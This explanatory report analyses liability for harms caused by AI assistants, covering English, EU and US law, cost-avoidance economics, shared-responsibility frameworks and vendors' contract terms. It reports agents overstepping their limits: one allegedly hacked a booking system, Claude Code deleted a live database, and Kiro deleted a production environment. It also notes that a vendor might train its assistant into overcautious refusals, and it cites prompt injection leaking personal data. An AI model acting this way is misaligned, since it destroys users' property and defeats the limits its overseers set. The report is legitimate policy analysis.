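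### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. The statement is guidance and doesn't bind courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The Taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes without a special AI law.

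Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Taskforce concluded that this liability doesn't extend to an AI tool, because the tool is not a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

This could leave injured people worse off when software replaces staff. If a clerk at the letting agency had carelessly sent seven tenants' statements to the wrong people, the tenants could have held the agency vicariously liable in negligence. If an assistant does the same, they need to show that a person or company was careless. In the invented case they could point to the vendor's matching rule or the contractor's unread log, but an agency that had chosen, tested and monitored its assistant carefully might have a good defence in negligence.

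One partial answer is a non-delegable duty, which an organisation can't discharge by handing the work to someone else. English courts recognise such duties only in certain situations, such as a hospital's care of its patients. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's final statement expanded its discussion of how these duties relate to AI harms.

The Taskforce would judge whether a business was negligent more by its choices in design, testing and deployment than by the faulty output itself. Professionals could be negligent for using an unsuitable model or failing to check its output. They could also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

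A developer or deployer could be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable. The Taskforce thinks liability for a criminal's misuse is unlikely unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. A vendor that connects such a model to people's mailboxes can foresee much more clearly what could go wrong there.

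Strict liability plays a smaller role in England than it will in the EU. Slaughter and May think it is probably relevant only to AI built into physical products, such as household appliances. A user in London whose assistant deletes family photographs would therefore probably have to prove negligence or rely on a contract. A user in Belfast may be better off because, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026), Northern Ireland also has to implement the EU Directive.

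### AI services as products in the United States

US product liability law developed around physical goods, so vendors can argue that an online AI service isn't a product. A federal court in Florida partly rejected that argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the Character.AI companion chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

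That distinction would probably help a user whose assistant deleted files, because a deletion command is an action by the software and expresses no idea. *Garcia*, however, was an early ruling by a single trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it. Other cases may resolve the question. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful deaths, mental distress and other harm, but these concern conversations, not delegated tasks.

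Two bills in Congress would move responsibility in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would leave more of the responsibility with professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, who use AI. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over that use, provided they had published certain information about their AI.

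For now, someone harmed by a delegated task depends mainly on state law, because Congress has not passed a general AI liability law. Axios describes the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal AI-specific law so far. Congress is also divided over whether technology companies should owe users a duty of care. A Senate bill would require covered platforms to use reasonable care when designing features that increase children's engagement, but the House passed a version without that requirement.

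### Should vendors be strictly liable?

The case for strict liability starts with failures that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Suppose a vendor tests its assistant well, but one task in a million still destroys files worth €2,000. If users delegate 100 million tasks a month, about 100 of those tasks will destroy files. Under negligence, the users bear these losses because nobody was careless. If courts treated each failure as a defect, strict liability would cost the vendor about €200,000 a month, or a fifth of a cent per task, which it could recover by raising prices slightly for all users.

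Strict liability also means that injured people don't have to argue about whether the vendor's tests were good enough, which usually requires expensive experts. EU lawmakers call strict liability the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly.

Under strict liability, a vendor that has to pay for losses it couldn't reasonably prevent may withdraw useful features or restrict what its assistant can do. Users also affect the risk by choosing which accounts to connect. For high-value tasks, strict liability could cost far more than a fraction of a cent per task, and cautious users would help pay for losses caused by reckless ones.

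Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo considers this harder to prove than strict liability, especially while norms for AI safety are still forming, but he thinks liability for negligence can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

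Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks opaque technology makes liability harder to prove, but not impossible. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that those hosting or deploying the models should bear some too when their choices contribute to the harm.

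Lior's reasoning would work for an assistant that deletes a folder it was told to keep. It works less well for the misread holiday request, which the user and the assistant might each have interpreted sensibly. If courts often infer fault from obvious errors, strict liability will matter less for those errors and more for rare failures that occur despite careful testing.

### What could the user have foreseen?

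A user is generally negligent only if they should have foreseen a risk of harm. In an Australian case described by Axios, a user asked an assistant to get them into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Few people would expect that outcome, though the user could have foreseen the assistant joining a waiting list or sending an annoying number of messages.

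If the developer couldn't predict the behaviour either, perhaps nobody is at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies the idea to assistants that commit crimes while pursuing a lawful goal. A planted command or an error may cause an assistant to depart from its instructions, and the user can't predict when. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

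That proposal concerns crimes, but compensation raises a similar question about how specifically a user must foresee an assistant's mistake to be responsible for it. Most people know that AI makes mistakes. If that general knowledge were enough, users would be responsible for practically everything their assistants did, and vendors could transfer the risk to them with a single sentence on the sign-up page. But users would almost never be responsible if they had to foresee the exact faulty command.

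Negligence law usually asks whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. An ordinary user can foresee that an assistant with access to every file might delete the wrong one. They probably can't foresee that a long session might erase their instruction to ask first, as Summer Yue believes happened with OpenClaw. A user becomes more responsible after seeing the problem or receiving a specific warning, but the vendor usually learns of it earlier.

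### Deleted family photographs under both sets of rules

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out the downloads folder on a home computer. If the folder contains a shortcut to another folder, the assistant sometimes deletes the original files in that other folder. The vendor has received 40 reports of this flaw in three weeks but has neither switched off the feature nor warned anyone.

The user has no backup and has given the assistant access to the whole disk, although the set-up screen also offered access to a single folder. The assistant deletes 14 years of family photographs and private papers. A recovery firm rescues some of the files for €1,400, and replacing documents costs the user another €600, for a total of €2,000.

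The user has a good case in negligence. The vendor could foresee that its assistant would destroy more files, and a careful company would have disabled the feature within days, which would have saved the photographs. The user's main difficulty may be persuading the court that deleted files count as damaged property.

The court would then consider the user's share of the responsibility. The missing backup made the loss much worse, though it didn't cause the deletion. English courts deal with a similar problem when an injured car passenger wasn't wearing a seat belt. They usually reduce the compensation by 25% if the belt would have prevented the injury entirely, and by 15% if it would have made the injury less severe. A 25% reduction would leave this user with €1,500. If the court also blamed the user for giving access to the whole disk and raised the reduction to 35%, the award would be €1,300.

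The comparison with seat belts has limits, because the law requires drivers and passengers to wear them but doesn't require anyone to back up family photographs. But most people know that disks fail, and a backup costs little. A court could reasonably find the user partly at fault while holding the vendor mostly responsible, because the vendor knew of this particular flaw and the user didn't.

The rules for sharing fault also vary by place. In California, a user who was 60% at fault could still recover 40% of the loss. Many other US states would give that user nothing, because they reject claims from people who were mostly to blame.

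**Under the Directive**, assuming the vendor first supplied the assistant in the EU after the new rules took effect, the claim would run as follows:

1. The files are private data, so their destruction counts. Any file the user also needed for work drops out of the claim.
2. The public is entitled to expect that an assistant clearing one folder won't destroy another, so the assistant is very probably defective.
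3. The vendor must disclose relevant evidence, including the 40 reports, once the user has presented a plausible claim. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
4. Deleted files are typical damage from a deletion flaw, so the court presumes that the flaw caused the loss.
5. The vendor can't claim that the defect was undiscoverable, because its customers had already discovered it.
6. The court decides whether the user was at fault and, if so, how much to deduct.

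The last step is the least certain, because the Directive's recitals mention a failure to install updates but not a missing backup. The user could argue that an assistant for the general public has to be safe for people who don't make backups, since the vendor knows that many don't. That is a strong argument that the assistant was defective, but a court could still find the user careless as well. The user would receive the full €2,000 if the court found them not at fault, or €1,500 if it deducted 25% for their carelessness. Any compensation for the distress of losing the photographs would depend on national law.

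With these facts, the two routes lead to similar sums. They differ more if the facts change:

| Change to the facts | Negligence | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor didn't know of the flaw, and reasonable tests would have missed it | The claim probably fails | The claim probably succeeds, unless nobody could have discovered the flaw |
| The files were the user's business records | The claim may succeed | No claim for the files |
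| An attacker's email triggered the deletion | Depends on whether the vendor should have prevented it | Full liability if poor security made the assistant defective |
| The user had ignored a specific warning about shortcuts | A larger deduction | A larger deduction or possibly no award, though the warning doesn't make the assistant safe |
| The assistant spent €2,000 on the wrong flights instead | The claim usually fails because the loss is purely financial | No claim |

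## Control: who is best placed to prevent the harm

If an assistant deletes a user's photographs, the user could have prevented the loss by keeping a backup, and the vendor could have prevented it by switching off the faulty feature after the first few reports. A court would ask whether each of them was careful enough. Another approach is to assign responsibility according to control, so that the party best able to prevent a harm pays for it. This gives that party a reason to prevent the next one and spares people from paying for harm they couldn't have stopped.

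A useful test of who is best placed to prevent a harm has to consider what each party would have had to do or give up to prevent it, and not only whether they could have, because nearly everyone involved could have. The user, for example, could have prevented the deletion by never installing the assistant.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The cheapest cost avoider is the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in work including a 1970 book on accidents. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives the example of a loss of 100 that the injurer can prevent for 10 and the victim for 20. Only the injurer should act, because the victim's precaution would cost another 20 and prevent nothing more. The cheapest cost avoider may have done nothing blameworthy, since the aim is to keep the total cost of accidents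 and precautions low.

A court may not know what each precaution would have cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) suggests the easier question of which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The vendor is usually better placed when the risk depends on the assistant's error rate, because it has records of millions of tasks, but the user is better placed to prevent mistakes about personal details, such as which weekend their children are free.

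Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes either party can prevent the accident alone. This is often untrue of AI assistants, because a vendor's checks miss some errors and a user's backups can't retrieve a sent email.

### When both sides can take care

Shavell's model for such cases adds up three costs and looks for the lowest total:

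x + y + p(x, y)L

For an AI assistant, x is what the vendor spends on care for each task, and y is what the user spends, including time. L is the loss if something goes wrong. The probability of that loss, p(x, y), depends on the care both take.

Shavell illustrates the model with a possible loss of 100, which could come from a driver hitting a cyclist:

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total |
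|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Cyclist only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Driver only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

If only one of them could take care, it should be the driver. But the cyclist's care costs 2 and reduces the expected loss by another 4, so both should take care. One party isn't excused just because the other is better placed to prevent the harm.

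Negligence law uses similar reasoning. In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss multiplied by its probability.

### A worked example for an assistant

Suppose an assistant makes an error in one task out of 1,000 and each error costs $400, for an expected loss of $0.40 per task. The vendor can add an automated check that costs $0.05 per task and cuts errors to one in 5,000. Or the user can spend a minute reviewing each task, which costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. Suppose the user catches 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.

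| Precaution | Vendor's cost (x) | User's cost (y) | Expected loss (pL) | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Vendor's check | $0.05 | $0 | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| User's review | $0 | $0.50 | $0.35 | $0.85 |
| Both | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.07 | $0.62 |

The vendor can clearly prevent the harm at a lower cost here. Having the user review every task is worse than taking no precautions, even if the user caught every error, because each review costs $0.50 and only $0.40 is at stake. The vendor's check would still be the best choice if it wrongly blocked 0.4% of tasks and each block wasted $2 of the user's time, because the total cost would rise by less than one cent per task.

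With the check in place, the user's review is still worth its cost for the few tasks where an error would cost more than about $18,400. If a clearer approval screen helped users catch half of the errors, that threshold would fall to $5,000. The vendor designs the screen and so influences how much harm a careful user can prevent.

If the user had to bear every loss, the vendor would save $0.05 per task by leaving the check out. The user can't install the check and may not know it is missing.

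### When only the user knows the missing fact

Suppose each user asks an assistant to order $400 worth of goods, and the assistant sends the goods to the address in the user's account. One order in 500 comes from someone who is about to move house, and that parcel is lost. The average loss is $0.80 per order.

A user who is moving can mention it in a few seconds, at a cost of perhaps $0.20. The vendor doesn't know who is moving, so it would have to ask everyone whether their address is still right. If each answer also costs $0.20 and 500 people have to answer to prevent one lost parcel, preventing that loss costs $100. Because the user can prevent it for 1/500 of that cost, the user should bear the loss if they don't mention the move.

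But some users who are moving will forget to mention it. If half of them do, the average loss is still $0.40 per order, so asking everyone a $0.20 question is worthwhile if it reliably reminds them. A vendor can foresee that users will forget and design for it.

Who is best placed to prevent the harm also depends on whether the assistant can read the user's mail. If it has just filed a removal company's confirmation, it can put the question to that one user for $0.20, so the vendor has less excuse if the assistant doesn't ask. Wider access lets an assistant prevent more mistakes, but it also exposes more of the user's private life, and it can't reveal an intention the user has never written down.

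### How paying for losses changes behaviour

If vendors had to compensate every loss in full, whatever the user did, users would have no financial reason to be careful. In the example of the driver and the cyclist, only the driver would take care, and the total would be 13 instead of 11. Likewise, a business might connect its only copy of a customer database to an assistant because the vendor would pay if the assistant deleted it. This argument is weaker when money can't replace what was lost. Most people would try to protect 14 years of family photographs even if they expected compensation.

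Reducing or refusing compensation for careless users restores their reason to take care. Shavell shows that strict liability with this defence and negligence can each lead both sides to take the right amount of care, if courts set the standards correctly.

Strict liability and negligence differ when courts can't observe a precaution, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror, to use Shavell's example. A court can see whether a vendor offered read-only access, but it can hardly judge whether the vendor tried enough unusual cases in training. Strict liability gives the vendor a reason to take even the precautions a court can't see. Courts can't see how attentively users read prompts either, and users are more careful when they bear their own losses. But a vendor's training decisions affect all its customers, while a user's inattention usually affects a single account, which is an argument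 for placing more of the burden on the vendor.

Liability also affects how much people delegate. Under a negligence rule, a careful vendor pays nothing for the losses that still occur, so it has little reason to discourage delegation that isn't worth the risk. Under strict liability with a defence for user carelessness, careful users are fully compensated, so they may delegate too much. Shavell found that no liability rule based only on how careful the parties were can lead both to choose the best levels of care and activity.

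Making vendors fully liable could also make assistants too cautious. Suppose booking the last seat on a flight is worth $50 to a user and carries a 1% chance of a $400 mistake. The booking is worth far more than the expected loss of $4. But a vendor that charges a flat monthly fee would bear that expected loss and earn nothing extra from the booking, so it might train the assistant to refuse, or to ask so many questions that someone else buys the seat. A $4 booking fee would solve the problem if users were willing to pay it.

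Shavell (2005) shows that, in theory, competition can make vendors careful without any liability if buyers can see how risky each company's product is, because they will then pay more for a safer one. If buyers know only the average risk across all products, a company can't charge more for being safer and has no reason to spend money on safety. Buyers of AI assistants are closer to the second case, since they can't inspect the model and can rarely measure how often it causes serious harm.

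### When several parties share control

A third party sometimes has control that neither the user nor the vendor has. If a mail provider offered a permission to file messages but not delete them, a sorting assistant given only that permission could not delete the user's mail. The provider might be the party that could prevent that harm most easily, even though it neither built the assistant nor chose to use it.

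Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a user, an assistant's provider and the platform where the user has an account. If the platform can block assistants at will, users and providers invest too little in making delegation work. If users can bring in any assistant they like, the provider invests too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. A platform would have to admit assistants that meet verifiable standards, such as keeping records and letting users withdraw access, but could refuse the rest. The model is theoretical, and its simulations illustrate the argument rather than estimate effects in any real dispute.

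In the earlier example, a $0.05 check prevents $0.32 of losses per task. A vendor that bears a tenth of the losses would save only $0.032 by installing the check, so it will leave it out. It has a financial reason to install the check once it bears about 16% of the losses. But if spending another $0.03 would prevent a further $0.04 of losses, the vendor would need to bear at least 75% of them to justify the expense. Splitting losses can therefore preserve the vendor's incentive to take cheap, effective precautions while weakening its incentive to take those that save only slightly more than they cost.

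One argument for users' responsibility is the "Downstream Principle" in Burgess's (2026) *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, which holds that whoever receives an offer and decides to act on it is responsible for that decision. On this view, users have the final responsibility for choosing to use an assistant, and they can protect themselves by arranging an alternative in case it fails.

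The same principle also gives the vendor a large share of the responsibility. The vendor's software turns the model's text into an action, so the vendor is responsible when the software accepts a bad recommendation. Burgess adds that the assistant, as a proxy for its designer's intentions, has the ultimate responsibility to shield the user from harm. The principle works less well when users lack information. They can decline to use an assistant, but that means giving up all of its actions because they can't predict which one will be bad.

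### Shared responsibility, from the cloud to assistants

Businesses faced a similar question when they began renting computers from cloud companies. The industry answered with the shared responsibility model, which Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* summarises as security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. The provider protects the buildings, hardware and underlying software, while the customer protects its own data, accounts and settings. For example, the provider has failed if a thief breaks into the data centre, and the customer has failed if it leaves a folder of medical records open to the public.

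The split of responsibility between customer and vendor depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare machines has the most control and therefore the most responsibility. One that rents a platform for building software has less of both, and one that uses a finished application has less still.

The article, an opinion piece by someone at a security company, argues that AI needs a similar division. The company's researchers had reported flaws in several AI tools, and the vendors almost always replied that the problem wasn't theirs. They accepted responsibility for the model's security but treated prompt injection and weaknesses in browsers as outside their programmes.

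The cloud model suits an assistant less well in one respect. A storage setting does the same thing every time, so the customer can check it and rely on it. A user who connects a mailbox also chooses a setting, but the AI model determines how that access is used, which can vary from day to day.

Two industry bodies published adaptations for AI in 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI approved CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) in May. It divides an AI system into five layers, running from business use down to the model, and says that each component should have exactly one accountable party. If an attacker's hidden instruction makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data, for example, CoSAI divides the failure like this:

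- The model provider answers for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it.
- The platform provider answers for the barriers that keep the damage from spreading.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs and limiting what data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation using the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and having a plan for incidents.

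CoSAI also shifts accountability as an assistant becomes more independent. When a person starts every action, the user or their organisation is accountable. When the assistant carries out approved plans or works under supervision, the application developer becomes accountable for its behaviour. When it acts alone and people deal only with exceptions, the developer shares accountability with the company supplying the underlying agent software, and the user's organisation remains accountable for the limits it set.

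That shift sensibly matches who has control, because a user who no longer chooses individual actions can't prevent individual mistakes. But it is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party, since at the highest levels two companies share accountability for the same behaviour. CoSAI says its framework doesn't assign legal liability, which it leaves to law and contracts.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) followed in June. It builds on an earlier scheme that divides 247 security objectives among five roles, from the cloud provider to the customer. Its main addition is an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the assistant does and can't transfer that accountability to anyone else.

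The two approaches are compatible if they serve different purposes. An outsider who suffers harm needs one party to approach, as the letting agency's tenants did, while the companies behind the assistant need to know which of them must repair which part. But making a private person the "owner" of a dot, accountable for everything it does, would give them far more responsibility than control.

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* distinguished model developers, deployers and users, and argued that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. This rule is looser than CoSAI's because it allows more than one party to be accountable for the same harm. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI, aimed mainly at organisations that deploy it. The government advises these organisations to limit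 an assistant's access in advance, make people accountable for the assistant, and use technical controls. It also expects users to act responsibly, but tells organisations to give them the information and training to do so.

### Who does what while the assistant is running

These frameworks mostly assume that the customer is an organisation. Several of CoSAI's tables put "End User/Organization" in a single column, and one of them makes that column accountable for managing access. A company can give that job to an administrator, while a private person may not know that the job exists. A realistic division would look more like this:

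| Duty | Private person | Company | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set access | Chooses which accounts to connect | An administrator sets limits for each role | Offers narrow permissions and safe defaults |
| Keep backups | Keeps a copy that the assistant can't reach | IT staff make copies and test restoring them | Saves the earlier state before its software changes anything |
| Keep logs | Looks at the activity history in the app | Stores logs and decides how long to keep them | Records each action in a form that customers can read |
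| Monitor | Reads notifications and checks important results | Assigns someone to watch for problems | Looks for patterns across all customers |
| Stop | Pauses the assistant or disconnects accounts | Cuts off access for all staff | Switches off a faulty feature for everyone |
| Repair | Reverses what they can and reports the problem | Restores systems and informs the people affected | Fixes the flaw and warns other customers |

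CoSAI says individual AI users should follow the usage rules, report anything odd and limit the data they put in, which is closer to what a household can manage. For companies that let assistants act with little supervision, it recommends testing the emergency stop every month or after each new release. No household will do that, so private users depend on the vendor to make sure the pause button works.

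People who work alone can end up with a company's duties and nobody to share them with. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it deleted the live site, including a database with years of course data. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify which systems were real. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

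Grigorev had considerable control, since Claude Code has settings that make it ask for approval before acting. But Grigorev was the administrator, the reviewer and the person in charge of backups. In a company, a colleague might have noticed the set-up mistake before it caused harm. It is reasonable to expect more of an engineer running a live database than of someone sorting holiday photographs, but a vendor can foresee that many of its professional customers work without a second reviewer.

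### The Kiro outage and "user error"

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour interruption affected a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their cloud spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro, to make changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran.

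Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they didn't. A senior employee described this outage and an earlier one involving another AI tool as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and later told GeekWire that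 the other incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In both accounts of the December outage, an AI tool was involved and permissions were too broad. The accounts differ over which of these facts to call the cause, and Amazon calls the tool's involvement a coincidence.

In Shavell's terms, permissions mainly determine L, the damage one bad decision can do, while the assistant's judgement affects p, how often it makes one. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete it to solve the same problem. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders would need error rates for people and assistants on similar jobs to check whether they are.

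At least four precautions might have prevented the outage:

| Precaution | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Limiting the engineer's role to the access the job needed | The staff who manage access at AWS |
| Requiring a second person to approve changes to a live system | AWS management |
| Checking what Kiro planned to do before letting it act | The engineer |
| Making Kiro stop before deleting a live environment, whatever its user's permissions | The team that designs Kiro |

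Only the third was clearly under the control of the person using Kiro. AWS later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems and trained its staff, which suggests it thought the organisation was well placed to prevent a repeat. "User error" is a fair description if the user is AWS, which set the permissions and the review rules, but it is misleading if it suggests that one engineer was mainly to blame. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and an employer that pushes its staff to use a tool has more reason to provide safeguards.

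A similar argument followed in March, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. The deletion may have been an honest correction or an attempt to protect the company's image. Amazon said publicly that only one incident had involved AI tools and that AI wasn't the cause. It blamed a user error by an engineering team and said its own systems had failed to contain the effects. By that account, the design of Amazon's systems was also part of the cause.

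In the December outage, the label didn't affect which company bore the loss, because Amazon was the vendor, the deployer and the engineer's employer. It matters more to Kiro's outside customers, since the cloud model makes them responsible for access settings. Suppose a five-person firm gives Kiro an administrator's role, and Kiro deletes the firm's live system to fix a minor fault. The firm should bear much of the loss if Amazon had offered a narrower role and explained the danger clearly. Amazon should bear a substantial share if Kiro had enough information to tell that the system was live and deleted it without asking, because Amazon could have made Kiro ask first for every customer with a single change.

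## Contract terms and insurance: how losses are moved by agreement

If an AI assistant deletes a small firm's live system, the firm's contract with the vendor may decide who bears the loss before any court considers who could have prevented it most cheaply. The vendor writes that contract, and the customer accepts it when signing up. Either can also pay an insurer to take on part of the risk.

### Four clauses and one $10,000 loss

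Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an assistant and, after a year, asks it to remove duplicate files from a drive. It deletes the originals too, and restoring them costs $10,000. Without special terms, the user could recover up to $10,000 by showing that the vendor broke its contract or was careless. Four common clauses change this:

| Clause | What it does | Effect on the $10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
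| Disclaimer of warranty | Removes promises the law would otherwise add to the contract, such as that the product is fit for its purpose | The user needs another basis for a claim, such as negligence, or bears all $10,000 |
| Cap on liability | Limits what the vendor pays even when it is at fault | With a cap of one year's fees, the vendor pays $240 and the user bears $9,760 |
| User responsibility | Makes the user answer for what the assistant produces and does | The vendor can argue that the user should have checked the deletions. If that halves the claim to $5,000, the cap still cuts it to $240 |
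| Indemnity | Commits one party to cover another's loss | If the files belonged to the user's sports club and the club won $10,000 from the vendor, the user would have to repay the vendor |

An indemnity can cost users money even when they have lost nothing themselves, and a cap on the vendor's liability doesn't limit what the user owes.

Many contracts also exclude whole types of loss. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) rule out damages for lost data, so a user whose files disappeared might not even receive the $240.

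### The terms of nine providers

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 contract documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. The study, published in May, started from a list of 90 systems and industry summaries, and kept widely used tools whose terms were public. Two researchers read the documents independently, sorted the clauses by subject (ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and automated or delegated use), and discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

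The providers generally let users keep what the tool produces but make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Treude writes that users may receive rights, "but responsibility stays with them".

The providers differed more on indemnities. Replit's terms require users to cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor, another coding tool, asks users to indemnify it against claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content they submit. OpenAI indemnifies some business customers against claims that the assistant's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers lose this protection if they switched off or ignored relevant safety features, and it wouldn't cover the loss of deleted files.

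Treude calls the findings preliminary, and some of the documents date from 2023 and 2024, before assistants could do as much on their own. But *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in the terms of six generative AI services. All six made users liable for inputs and outputs, and none explained how users could control the outputs they were liable for.

Treude's main criticism is that these contracts treat everything an assistant does as the user's own use of a tool. That made sense when a developer accepted or rejected each suggested line of code, but it makes less sense when the assistant plans and carries out a long series of changes.

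Cursor's terms of August 2026 make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also sells a feature that evaluates and approves code changes using criteria the user set once. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) points out that, on an ordinary reading of the contract, users stay responsible even when they leave the evaluation to Cursor's own software. A user could therefore bear the loss if that software evaluates a change badly.

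### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of users

OpenAI updated its terms for dots on 13 November 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions dots take and require users to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", and warn them not to rely on any action without "independently confirming" its accuracy.

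| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "As is" | "As is" and "as available" |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Cap for a user who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 |
| Who owes an indemnity | Businesses and organisations only | All users, including private individuals |

If the sports club recovered its $10,000 from the vendor, a private user of Claude might therefore have to repay Anthropic, while a private user of a dot would owe OpenAI nothing under this clause.

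OpenAI's duty of oversight is the more realistic of the two because it varies with the stakes. Someone who asks a dot to compare hotels doesn't have to check it as closely as someone who lets it pay bills. But the duty includes reviewing the dot's actions, so a careful user could still be responsible for an error that most people would miss, just as most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous commands.

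OpenAI also tells users to report purchase errors promptly to their bank or payment provider, although card rules give no specific right to a refund for an authorised but unwanted purchase. Most other disputes go to private arbitration, and users can't join a class action, in which many people sue together. New users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days, and anyone can still use a small claims court. The ban on class actions matters because few people will pursue a $240 loss on their own, even if thousands lost the same amount.

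### What a contract cannot take away

A contract binds only the parties to it. The letting agency's assistant sent seven tenants' bank statements to strangers. Those tenants never accepted the vendor's terms, so a liability cap in those terms doesn't reduce their claims. If the vendor has to compensate them, it may be able to recover the money from the agency under an indemnity.

The EU Product Liability Directive doesn't let manufacturers use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person under its rules. If a defective assistant destroyed private files, a user in the EU could claim the full cost of restoring them, even if the contract capped the vendor's liability. The cap matters more when an assistant books flights for the wrong weekend, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

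Unfair-terms law gives consumers wider protection. Under EU law, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually stands. The UK applies a similar test and stops businesses from excluding their duty to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill.

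Neither system bans every liability cap. A court would probably be more willing to let the vendor of a $20 subscription limit compensation for a day's outage than to let it leave a consumer with $9,760 of damage from a flaw the vendor knew about. An unlimited indemnity from a private user would also be hard to defend.

OpenAI has separate terms for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Anthropic has separate terms for UK consumers. Under both companies' American terms, the limits on liability apply only as far as the law allows. US courts can refuse to enforce terms that are grossly one-sided, but this is usually harder to prove than unfairness is in Europe. California law, which governs OpenAI's American terms, doesn't let a company use a contract to avoid liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm.

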